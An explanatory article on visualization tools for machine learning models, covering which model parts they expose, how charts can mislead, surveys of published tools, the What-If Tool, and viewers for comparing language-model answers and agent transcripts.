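# Visualization tools for interpreting machine learning models: which aspects of models they expose

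## The parts of a trained model and the steps from model to picture

Visualization tools for machine learning models are programs that turn some part of a trained model into a picture. The pictures range from a bar chart of a classifier's mistakes to an interactive diagram of the steps inside a language model. A trained model, such as a spam filter or the language model behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers using example data, and they stay fixed afterwards.

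According to *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey of the field by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, people use these tools to understand how a model arrives at its outputs, find faults, choose between models and teach. Researchers had been drawing neural networks for years before Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method in 2014 that projects what an image model has learned back into pixels, which did much to popularize the field.

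A model is hard to draw because it contains several kinds of data: tables, which suit charts; a network, which suits a diagram; and numbers that change over time. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the model and identifies seven parts that software can record.

### Seven parts of a loan-approval model

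A lender might use a small model to assess loan applications. Its three input variables are the applicant's yearly income, existing debt (both in units of $10,000) and years in the current job. Its output is an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. The model has two internal units between the inputs and the output.

| Part | In the loan model |
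|---|---|
| Input data | Records of past applicants, which serve for training, and each new application |
| Training configuration | Settings that the developer picks beforehand, such as the number of passes through the data |
| Structure | Three input variables, two internal units, one output, and the connections between them |
| Learned parameters | Eleven numbers: eight that feed the internal units and three that feed the output |
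| Activations | The two numbers that the internal units produce for one particular applicant |
| Changes over time | The course of the parameters, or of the error rate, during training |
| Outputs | The probability for each applicant, and the resulting decision |

Parameters and activations are easy to mix up. The eleven parameters are the same for every applicant, but the two activations exist only while the model processes one application, so Wu and colleagues call them the "transient state". Published tools show outputs far more often than activations.

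A neural network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. Without that rule, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. In the loan model, the first internal unit computes income minus twice the debt, the second computes years in the job minus two, and both replace a negative result with zero. For an applicant with an income of $50,000, a debt of $10,000 and four years in the job, the activations are 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 − 2 = 2. The output layer adds half of each and subtracts 1.5, which gives 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻¹), converts this to a probability of about 0.73, and the lender approves the loan. This calculation can be checked by hand, but one prediction in a larger network can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025) writes in *Methods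 Overview* that a person has no chance of following them all.

A language model is a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which becomes "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model converts each token to a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each block contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. A head compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each earlier token, and the better the match, the more that earlier token contributes. A small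 layered network then processes each token's numbers separately. The model uses the final numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token.

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) presents a language model small enough to draw in full. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and its task is to output the most recent even number after every plus sign, so 5 3 8 7 + calls for 8. Each internal state is two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point on a page. After training, the plot of embeddings shows the even numbers spread out at the top, the odd numbers bunched in the centre, and the plus sign far from both. This suits the task, because the model has to distinguish the even numbers from one another but not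 the odd ones. In a plot of queries and keys, the keys of the even numbers lie close to the queries of the plus sign and those of the odd numbers lie well away, so a reader can see where the attention will go. Models in everyday use have hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, and a flat drawing has to leave out nearly all of them.

### From model to picture

Wu and colleagues describe a sequence that most tools follow. Software records a signal from the model, computes a quantity from it, filters or summarizes the result, encodes it visually and lets the user interact with it. Information can be lost at each step. McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) studied such losses for charts in general in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*. They call a chart a "mirage" if it seems to support a message at first reading but a closer look at the data or the analysis would undermine that message.

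**Recording.** A tool that logs only the loan model's outputs loses the activations, so it can't show why one applicant scored 0.73. The choice of cases also limits what a tool can show. A lender knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, so a chart of errors on past loans leaves those people out. McNutt and colleagues point out that crime maps have the same gap, because they usually draw on emergency calls and police reports, which leave out much financial crime. Most recording is passive, but some tools intervene by changing the input and recording how the output responds.

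**Computing a quantity.** The quantity a tool computes can change what its user concludes about the model. Suppose the loan model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. Its accuracy is 90 percent whether the 100 errors are scattered or all fall on people who recently changed jobs. During the training of Mahajne and Moldwin's model, the loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the actual next tokens, dropped steeply over the first 2,000 of 20,000 steps and went on falling. Yet the share of wrong answers after a plus sign stayed at about 90 percent, which is chance level, until roughly step 7,500. Until then, the model was learning how common each token is and how the plus sign differs from the numbers. Someone watching only the loss would have seen steady progress and not known that the model had yet to learn the rule itself.

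**Filtering and summarizing.** McNutt and colleagues plot world energy use from a public dataset of national statistics. In 2012, the total falls sharply but the average per country rises sharply. Both changes are artefacts, because the only countries with a figure for that year were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy in every year. A monthly average of loan approvals would mislead in the same way if the branches in poorer districts stopped reporting. Projection, which places points with many dimensions on a flat page, is also a summary, and Hohman and colleagues warn that its quality depends heavily on the algorithm.

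**Visual encoding** is the rule that turns a quantity into position, length, colour or shape. If a bar chart shows two applicants' probabilities, 0.73 and 0.76, on an axis that starts at 0.70, the second bar is twice as tall as the first. In the energy data, life expectancy rose by 4 percent between 2000 and 2011 and energy use rose by 30 percent, but the two lines rise together on a chart that gives each its own axis and starts one axis at 55.

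**Interaction.** Users who can click through to the underlying records can recover some of what the earlier steps removed, if the tool kept it. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a web browser and lets people expand an overview of the data flow down to the arithmetic of a single step. In a study with 90 participants, it improved non-experts' understanding more than a blog post or a video did. But interaction can also lead users to wrong conclusions. Someone who filters loan applications by branch and then by income may attribute a pattern to one branch when it holds for all applicants.

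McNutt and colleagues propose a partial remedy adapted from software testing, in which the reader alters the data, redraws the chart and compares the two versions. The reader has reason to distrust the chart if it looks the same after half the records are removed, or if a trivial change to the data transforms it. In their experiments, this method reliably flagged mirages across several chart types. But it only tests whether the chart matches the data, so it cannot detect that someone recorded the wrong thing.

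### Same outputs, different computations

Even a completely accurate picture of a model's inputs and outputs may not show how the model works. Suppose the lender records steady employment twice: x₁ is 1 if the applicant claims it on the form, and x₂ is 1 if the employer confirms it. The two are equal in all the lender's data. If model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂, their outputs match for every applicant in the data, even though each model ignores the variable the other uses.

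| x₁ (form) | x₂ (employer) | Occurs in the data? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

Models A and B give the same output for every real applicant, so any chart a tool draws from these records and outputs is the same for both. They share one input–output relation over the data, meaning the way the output varies with the input, but they differ in mechanism, the chain of internal steps that produces the output. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene by feeding in a combination such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, or inspect the weights. The difference has a practical consequence, because an applicant who lies on the form would get a loan from A but not from B.

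Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use model A to show how a tool can go wrong here. Suppose x₁ is 1 for half the applicants, so that the average output is 1/2. The applicants with x₂ = 1 all have x₁ = 1 as well, so their average output is 1. But setting x₂ to 1 for everybody, without changing x₁, leaves the average at 1/2. This difference between observing a value and setting it also affects attributions, which are scores that assign parts of an output to the input variables. An approved applicant's output is 1/2 above average. An attribution based on observing values splits this equally, giving 1/4 to each variable even though model A never uses x₂, while one based on setting values gives x₂ nothing.

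Which kind of attribution is better depends on what the user wants to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on real loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's input variables by each kind of attribution, then reset up to ten of them to their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the rankings based on setting variables, because attributions based on observing them spread credit to correlated variables that may have no effect on the output. An applicant who wants to know what to change should therefore get attributions based on setting. The researchers also simulated patients' response to a drug so that it depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Attributions based on observing recovered more of the 40, because the model used only a few genes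 from each correlated group. A biologist looking for causes cares about the unused genes too.

Changing the inputs is not always enough to expose a mechanism. A model C that computes 1 − (1 − x₁) matches model A on all four rows of the table, and only its internal steps distinguish it from A. Examining the internal steps may not identify a single mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two internal layers of three units, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 different ways on average, all consistent with its activations. Widening the layers from two units to five increased the median number of such explanations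 per network from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so large models may be less ambiguous, though nobody has shown this. Méloux and colleagues also concede that an explanation that predicts and helps control a model's behaviour may be good enough for many purposes, even if it is not unique. Still, their result matters for faithfulness, the degree to which a picture matches what the model computes, because a diagram of a mechanism can pass a demanding test that thousands of incompatible diagrams would also pass.

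### One prediction or the whole model

Pictures also differ in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. Molnar separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global ones, which describe average behaviour over a dataset. A breakdown of the 0.73 for one loan applicant is local, and a curve of the average approval probability against income is global. A local explanation may not hold for the next applicant, and a global average may not match any applicant. For example, if a longer loan term raises the probability by 0.1 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average curve for loan term is flat.

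The same thing happens inside language models. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) studied a standard task: completing a sentence such as "Kelly and Jack went to the shop, and Jack gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier studies had mostly averaged over many prompts and described a single internal pathway for the task. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, varying the order of the names and the surrounding wording, and traced a separate pathway for each prompt the model completed correctly.

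Franco and colleagues tested three models, and none had a single pathway for the task. In GPT-2 Small, the pathways fell into two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. Averaging over all the prompts would blend these families into one diagram. As a compromise between showing a single prompt and the whole task, Franco and colleagues suggest showing the one traced pathway in each family that most resembles the others. This works less well for the largest model, Gemma-2 2B, where two prompts from the same template had pathways nearly as different as two prompts from anywhere in the set.

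## What published tools show: two surveys of the research

A visualization tool can show any of the seven parts of a model, but nearly all the tools that visualization researchers publish show the model's outputs, and fewer show its internals. The most detailed evidence is a count that Wu and colleagues published in March 2026 with their list of the seven parts. A 2023 survey examined what people did with such tools and found that only about a third of the publications reported an effect on the model.

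### How earlier surveys sorted the tools

Wu and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier surveys of model visualization, 16 of which propose a way of classifying the tools. The most popular schemes classify tools by the user's goal. In *Towards better analysis of machine learning models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) distinguish between understanding a model, diagnosing its faults and refining it. Under this scheme, a chart of the loan model's errors and a diagram of its two internal units could both count as diagnosis, although they show different aspects of the model.

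Other surveys follow the steps of building a model. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) sorts 200 papers by what a user might need to trust: the raw data, the processed data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, or the evaluation. A developer can use such a scheme to find a tool for the job at hand, but it is less useful for finding out which numbers inside a model the tools read. Wu and colleagues wanted to fill that gap.

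### From 1,052 papers to 331 figures

Wu and colleagues began with 1,052 papers from IEEE VIS, the leading academic conference on visualization. They included only papers from VAST, its track on interactive data analysis, for 2010 to 2020, and all papers for 2021 to 2024 because the conference had merged its tracks. A search for four broad words ("model", "learning", "analytics" and "analysis") reduced the pool to 514. They then used two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.1, to classify these papers by title and abstract, and kept the 136 that both models classified as being about model visualization.

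The researchers coded the figures in 46 of these papers by hand. DeepSeek-V3.2 coded the other 90, using the hand-coded papers as examples. Each paper could contribute at most three figures. The language model found no qualifying figure in eight papers, which left 128 papers with 331 figures. Each figure has labels for the part of the model it shows, the type of data, the type of chart and the purpose.

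### Outputs in nearly every paper

Of the 128 papers, 93.8 percent display outputs and 58.6 percent display input data. In 69.5 percent, one purpose is to evaluate performance. Most papers rely on ordinary statistical charts, and few introduce a new visual metaphor. Wu and colleagues show the results for structure, parameters and activations only as bars in a chart, without percentages.

The 93.8 percent of papers that display a model's outputs may include some that also show its internals. For example, a paper with one error chart and two pictures of activations counts as displaying outputs. The share of papers that show internals may therefore be higher than 6.2 percent.

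Wu and colleagues also counted "paths", which run from the part of the model through the data type and the chart type to the purpose. A figure with several labels at any step has a path for every combination. For example, a figure for the loan model might show both the applicants' records and the model's decisions, and contain both categories and quantities. With one chart type and one purpose, it would have 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 paths. The 331 figures had 1,000 paths, an average of about three each.

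| Label | Share of papers | Share of paths |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 93.8% | 52.7% |
| Data in categories, such as "approved" and "refused" | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Data with several quantities per item | 72.7% | 30.4% |
| Statistical charts | 68.8% | 48.7% |
| Performance evaluation | 69.5% | 53.3% |

Outputs are still the most common starting point among the paths, but nearly half the paths start from another part of the model. Another 235 paths end in the relation between inputs and outputs, making it the second most common purpose. Counting by paper doesn't show how much space each part gets, while counting by path gives extra weight to crowded figures.

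### How far the count can be trusted

Language models coded 226 of the 331 figures, so the result depends on their accuracy. To test this, Wu and colleagues set aside one hand-coded paper at a time, had DeepSeek-V3.2 label its figures, and compared the labels with their own. For the part of the model shown, DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned 122 labels, of which 106 were right, and missed 22 of the hand-coded labels. Its micro-F1 score was 0.848 out of a possible 1. The scores were lower for purpose (0.808), chart type (0.753) and data type (0.743).

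Errors on this scale are unlikely to overturn the main result. About 120 papers have the label for outputs. Even if it were wrong for one in eight, 105 would remain, or 82 percent of the total. The rarer labels are less certain. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so a language model can score well by recognizing outputs reliably, even if it recognizes activations poorly.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked from captions and nearby paragraphs, not from the pictures. In a separate test of identifying relevant figures, it found 73 of the 105 that human coders had marked. The limit of three figures per paper may also have affected the results. The procedure gave priority to figures that provide an overview, show performance or show a mechanism, so the high share for performance evaluation may partly reflect that priority.

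In a later survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) examined 184 papers from IEEE VIS between 2016 and 2025. Six people coded the papers, and in a sample of 41 that two of them coded independently, they agreed 94 percent of the time. The survey found common statistical charts in 69 percent of the papers, almost exactly the share that Wu and colleagues report.

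The two surveys seem to disagree about what the tools display because they categorize it differently. Xing and colleagues, who call the distribution "relatively balanced", count predicted labels, other output results and performance data as three separate categories, which makes each look smaller. Wu and colleagues would put most of these under outputs.

The imbalance also appears when Xing and colleagues sort the displays by stage of work. They identified 118 workflows in which a tool helps develop a model. Of these, 95 display data from the evaluation of a trained model, compared with 33 for data preparation, 27 for training and 25 for choosing the settings. This supports the overall pattern, but evaluation covers more than outputs, since a developer can also inspect a trained model's activations at that stage.

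The bigger problem is that both surveys cover papers from only one conference. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the collection Chatzimparmpas and colleagues started with 200 papers has grown to 542. That is over four times as many as Wu and colleagues analysed, though the collection's subject is trust rather than model visualization itself. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of ways to make language models safer, lists many visual tools for language models, including some that let users edit a token or an attention weight and see the effect.

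The count by Wu and colleagues also leaves out tools that AI laboratories release, such as those for examining attention heads or tracing the steps inside a language model. The 93.8 percent therefore describes what one academic community published up to 2024. It would probably be lower if the count included the laboratories' tools, because many of them are made to show a model's internals.

### Rarer work with more citations

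Wu and colleagues also asked which kinds of work other researchers cite. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so they gave each paper a weight:

w = citations / (2026 − year of publication + 1)

A 2018 paper with 90 citations and a 2024 paper with 30 both get a weight of 10. Each part of the model then gets the combined weight of the papers that show it, as a share of the total weight. Suppose two of ten papers show activations and have a weight of 30 each, while the other eight have a weight of 5 each. Activations then appear in 20 percent of the papers but get 60 percent of the weight.

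In the real data, structure and activations each account for a larger share of the citation weight than of the papers. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that studies of mechanisms are fewer but more influential, but a handful of famous papers could produce the same gap, because citations are usually very unevenly distributed. Timing could also contribute if many of these papers came out when deep learning was new to the field and had an unusually large audience. Dividing citations by a paper's age corrects for neither effect. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, not whether a picture is faithful to the model or useful to developers.

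### A rise after 2017 and a possible recent drop

Wu and colleagues report in their results that structure, parameters and activations appear more often after 2017. In their discussion, they write that work on structure, activations and the relation between inputs and outputs has dropped in recent years, and they call for a renewed effort to show what happens inside the models. Both statements can be true if such work rose from a low level, peaked and then declined.

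The yearly curves are better evidence for the rise than for the decline. They show the percentage of each year's papers that display a given part, and since 2017 there have been only 11 to 16 papers a year, so a single paper can move a curve by six to nine percentage points. If the number of papers showing activations fell from six to four in a year with 14 papers, the share would fall from 43 to 29 percent. That drop would look steep on the chart but could easily be due to chance.

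The early years have even fewer papers, with an average of under seven a year between 2010 and 2016. But several years of data support the rise after 2017, and it fits the spread of neural networks, which have more internal parts that need explaining than most older models. The recent drop is harder to interpret because the source of the papers changed in 2021 from one track to the whole conference. Research on internals may also have moved elsewhere, for example to AI laboratories, so a drop at IEEE VIS may not mean a drop overall.

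### What people did with the tools

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) studied whether visualization tools help anyone, which can't be learned by counting what the tools display. They looked at tools said to improve a model by involving human experts. From 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022, they identified 76 that presented an interactive visualization, explained how it could change some part of the machine learning process, stated design goals and included an evaluation. They sampled 52 of those 76 and spent two to three hours on each.

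In 27 of the 52 papers, someone acted on an insight from the tool, for example by correcting training labels or changing a network's layers. An expert took at least one such action in 15 of these papers, and in the other 12 the papers' own authors did so in a case study. Another 15 papers only suggested actions, and ten described none.

Only 19 papers described or quantified the effect of an action, usually as a change in accuracy or error. In one, an expert added a normalization step to an image classifier, retrained it and lowered the error by 9 percent.

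Even a measured improvement is limited evidence of a tool's value. Suppose a developer uses a tool to discover that the loan model's errors fall on people who recently changed jobs, then adds more such people to the training data, and accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent. This shows that the tool can help. To show that it helps in general, researchers would need more cases and a comparison with what developers achieve without it. Subramonyam and Hullman found that many papers drew general conclusions from one to three examples.

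The examples were also fairly easy. Nine papers used ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), seven used CIFAR-10 (small images), and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Machine learning researchers have studied these collections for years, and some papers supported their tool by showing that it revealed known patterns. This is a sensible first check, but a tool that passes it may not reveal anything new. One tool's developers said that MNIST was too simple to teach them much about diagnosing or refining a model.

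The studies that informed the designs involved only 2 to 20 participants, and in three papers the authors were the experts. Several teams consulted the same experts on the design and then on the quality of the finished tool. All 52 papers included a case study, but only eight measured how well users performed.

Subramonyam and Hullman do not dismiss this work, since exploration is normal in a young field, but they object to claims that go beyond the evidence. They recommend that authors report the model's performance before and after any change, the failures and confusion they observed among users, and how long they searched for the insights they present. Without the search time, readers can't tell whether a striking example took ten minutes or three months to find.

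These results are partly out of date, since the sample ends in 2022 and 20 of the 52 tools were for convolutional networks, a type of neural network used mainly for images. In the newer survey by Xing and colleagues, 60.3 percent of papers report an action that users carried out within the tool, and another 12.5 percent report one carried out elsewhere, for instance by writing code. The remaining 27.2 percent describe an action only as a possibility or mention none. The share reporting actions within the tool has grown, reaching roughly 65 percent for papers from 2022 to 2025.

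Together, 72.8 percent of these papers report an action, compared with 52 percent in the older survey. Some of the increase may be real, but the two surveys selected and coded papers differently. Xing and colleagues recorded whether a paper reports an action, but not whether the model improved, so their survey has no figure to compare with the 19 out of 52. They describe their findings as unequivocal evidence for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, but a count of actions that the tools' own designers chose to report cannot establish those merits.

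Other recent assessments suggest that the old weaknesses persist. According to *Complex Cognition* (2026), researchers still evaluate visual analytics systems mainly through case studies and interviews, which cannot show that a system caused an improvement. Experiments with users could show this, but they are less common. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024) reports that many systems built for a particular application are never used in practice.

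### Why outputs may dominate

The researchers partly explain these patterns. Xing and colleagues expected displays to cluster around evaluation because that stage produces plenty of data, such as performance scores and predictions. Wu and colleagues say the most straightforward way to turn a model's signals into data is to compare its predictions with the correct answers. Few displays show change over time, which they attribute to the extra effort of measuring it. In their view, showing how a whole model works would require visualization researchers and AI researchers to work together.

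Other reasons are plausible inferences. Outputs allow comparison between models of different kinds. If the lender replaced its neural network with a decision tree, the two internal units and their activations would disappear, but both models would still give a probability for each applicant. Outputs also relate directly to how many borrowers repay, which the lender cares about and can measure. An activation of 3 in the first internal unit is neither good nor bad in itself. The research also concentrates on tasks where success is easy to score. Of the papers that Xing and colleagues examined, 43.5 percent deal with classification, in which a prediction is either right or wrong.

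Demand may also play a role. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 27 people with experience of machine learning what they wanted to see visualized. Five wanted everything. Four mentioned the importance of input variables, four the influence of the data and three the evaluation, while only one mentioned learned features, the patterns of activations that respond to something describable. The group was small, and the researchers asked specifically about trust. Most respondents rejected the idea that one well-designed performance score would be enough, but few asked to see the model's internals.

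Finally, many users have no access to a model's internals. Xing and colleagues estimate that the share of papers on tools for models already in use rose from about 10 percent in 2016 to 2018 to about 30 percent in 2022 to 2025. Many of the newer tools let people work on a language model's answers by rewriting their prompts, without changing the model. If a company offers its model only as an online service, a tool built on that service can record the prompts and answers but usually not the activations. This limited access might also explain some of the recent drop in work on mechanisms, if the drop is real.

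## Outputs and inputs: confusion matrices and the What-If Tool

Most published tools display a model's outputs. For a classifier, the basic display is the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each combination of prediction and correct answer occurs. It can be made without access to the model's internals, so it works for any classifier.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 past loans, of which 100 ended in default. Default is the "positive" class, meaning the outcome the lender wants to detect. A constant model predicts that everybody will repay. A screening model predicts 160 defaults and is right about 80 of them.

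| | Constant model: default | Constant model: repayment | Screening model: default | Screening model: repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaulted | 0 true positives | 100 false negatives | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Borrower repaid | 0 false positives | 900 true negatives | 80 false positives | 820 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are true positives or true negatives, and both models get 900 out of 1,000 right. But the constant model misses every default, while the screening model catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 80 people who repaid. Which model is better depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the lender. If a missed default costs five times as much as a wrongly refused loan, the constant model's errors cost as much as 500 wrongly refused loans, and the screening model's cost as much as 180 (20 × 5 + 80).

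### Calibration plots

A confusion matrix reduces each probability to a yes or a no, so predicted risks of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. A calibration plot checks the probabilities themselves. Software sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and computes two averages for each bin k, which contains nₖ cases:

qₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ pᵢ and rₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of default for borrower i, and yᵢ is 1 if that borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Each bin becomes a point, with the average prediction qₖ on the horizontal axis and the observed rate rₖ on the vertical axis. The points of a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

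ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |rₖ − qₖ|

Suppose the screening model gives the 160 borrowers it flags an average risk of 0.70 and the other 840 an average of 0.04. The observed rates are 80/160 = 0.50 and 20/840 = 0.024. The model overstates the risk in both groups, and its calibration error is about 0.05.

The constant model could do better on this test. If it gives every borrower a risk of 0.10 and exactly 10 percent of borrowers default, its single point lies on the diagonal and its calibration error is zero. But its predictions never cross the 0.5 threshold and are useless for choosing borrowers, so a developer needs both displays.

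### Five operations in the What-If Tool

Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, shows charts of a model's outputs next to controls for experimenting on the model. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe its design in *The What-If Tool* (2019). The tool needs only a trained model and a sample of data, and using it takes little code. The team first intended it for journalists and activists as well, but few of them have a trained model to load, so the audience turned out to be more technical.

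| Operation | What the tool does | New input to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting | Draws each case as a dot, placed and coloured by input variable, prediction or error | No |
| Slicing | Computes a separate confusion matrix for each subgroup | No |
| Editing | Runs the model again on a case that the user has changed | Yes |
| Nearest different prediction | Searches the loaded data for the most similar case with another outcome | No |
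| Moving the threshold | Turns the existing scores into decisions by a new cut-off | No |

Of the five, only editing changes the input. The What-If Tool also automates such edits by varying one input variable over a range of values and plotting the results as a curve.

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the What-If Tool on 500 people from US census data, with a neural network that predicts who earns at least $50,000 a year. One person, with a capital gain of $3,411, gets a score of 0.336, so the network classifies them as a low earner. Editing the gain to $20,000 raises the score to 0.991. But the most similar person classified as a high earner has no capital gain at all, is slightly younger and works longer hours. The curve for capital gains shows why. About 90 percent of people in the data have none, and the network has learned that a small gain points to a low income and a large one to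 a high income, while zero points to neither. Someone who had only edited the gain upwards might have concluded that a larger gain always raises the score.

To find the most similar case, the What-If Tool calculates a distance for each variable and, by default, sums them. For a numeric variable, the distance is the difference between the two cases divided by the variable's standard deviation, so a $10,000 gap in income adds 0.5 if the standard deviation is $20,000. For a categorical variable, a match adds nothing, and a mismatch adds the probability that two random cases share a value. The search therefore favours cases that differ in variables with many categories, because a mismatch in a variable with 1,000 equally common values adds only 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a variable with two.

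**Slicing.** Suppose the 100 defaults in the lender's data divide evenly by sex and age, and the screening model's 20 misses fall as follows.

| Missed defaults | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Men | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Slicing by sex shows 10 misses out of 50 for women and the same for men. Slicing by age also shows equal numbers of misses in the two groups. The problem appears only when the user slices by sex and age together. Wexler and colleagues built the tool with such combinations in mind, and cite a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial image classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women.

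But the user has to choose the right pair of variables. A model with 20 input variables has 190 pairs, and the tool's performance table takes at most two variables at a time. A similar pattern that depends on three variables could be hidden in every pair. Some users wanted the tool to search automatically for subgroups with poor results, a feature Wexler and colleagues left to future work.

Users can enter how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and the What-If Tool finds the cut-off score for a positive prediction that gives the lowest total weighted error on the loaded data. It can also set a separate cut-off for each subgroup to meet a chosen definition of fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires similar shares of positive predictions in every group. In the census data, more men than women have high incomes, so the tool raises the cut-off for men and lowers it for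 women, without changing the model or its scores.

None of the four operations that leave the input unchanged can distinguish models A and B, the two loan models that infer steady employment from different input features. Their confusion matrices are identical in every slice, and a search for the nearest different prediction finds the same people for both. Only editing an input can distinguish them, and only if someone tries a combination of values that never occurs in the data.

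### Case studies and current status

Wexler and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples and a model that was already in use. The curve for one input variable was flat for every example, although the researcher expected the variable to matter. A bug that had gone unnoticed for some time was keeping the variable from reaching the model.

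In the second case, a software engineer compared two models that predict a patient's future health measurement from an earlier one. The first model's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The engineer traced this to code that had swapped the first and last measurements in the training data. "The model was just solving a different problem," the engineer said. The same code had also swapped the measurements in the test data, so the error scores looked reasonable, and no confusion matrix or error chart could have revealed the mistake.

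In the third case, students at MIT trained a model on records of more than 150,000 police stops in Boston to imitate the decision to search or frisk someone. For many stops, the nearest stop with a different prediction differed only in the officer, apart from date and time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than age, gender or race. Such pairs are good evidence that the model uses the officer's identity, but weaker evidence that it matters most, because changing the officer adds very little distance under the tool's formula if the data contain many officers.

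All three are success stories chosen by the tool's developers, with no comparison group. Subramonyam and Hullman found the same weakness across the field. The three cases do show that the tool can find real faults. There was also demand for this kind of exploration, which most of the 27 people surveyed by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues gave the highest possible score as a way to build trust in a model.

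Google no longer actively develops the What-If Tool. The software-tracking site RepositoryStats dates its latest release, version 1.8.1, to October 2021, and the package index PyPI still offers that version in late 2026. The release notes for TensorBoard, the Google dashboard that included the tool, list it as "unsupported" and direct users to Google's Learning Interpretability Tool.

### Comparing the answers of language models

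A language model's answer to an open-ended question is rarely just right or wrong, so developers often compare answers directly. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024), a Google tool, lists two models' answers to the same prompts in a table and summarizes when, why and how they differ. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) is designed for closer reading. It places two answers side by side, marks the words that differ and can show how probable each token was.

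Two single answers can mislead, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents GROVE, a tool that displays many answers at once. GROVE draws each answer as a path from word to word and merges words that match or have similar meanings, so common phrasings become large shared nodes. When asked repeatedly for a short biography of an invented historical figure, a model named most of the figures Elara, a pattern nobody would notice from one answer. Merging could lead a reader to follow the start of one answer into the end of another and read a sentence the model never wrote. GROVE reduces this risk by drawing each answer as its own continuous line.

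Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three experiments with online participants.

| Task | People in the comparison | More accurate display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of answers is more diverse | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

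The diversity task counted a choice as correct if the model had produced that set at the higher temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so in some pairs the other set may have been more varied. The comparisons also exclude 11 of 47 participants in the first experiment and 18 of 44 in the second because they did not complete the task with both displays. Even so, the results suggest that a summary picture helps people see the overall shape of the answers, and that they should still read the text for details.

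### Viewers for long agent transcripts

Many language models now work as agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Their transcripts can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers often have another model read them first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents, used GPT-5 to examine 2,184 transcripts through a tool called Docent. Other tools draw the agent's steps. For example, *TraceView* (2026) turns the work of code-repair agents into a graph of thoughts, actions and results.

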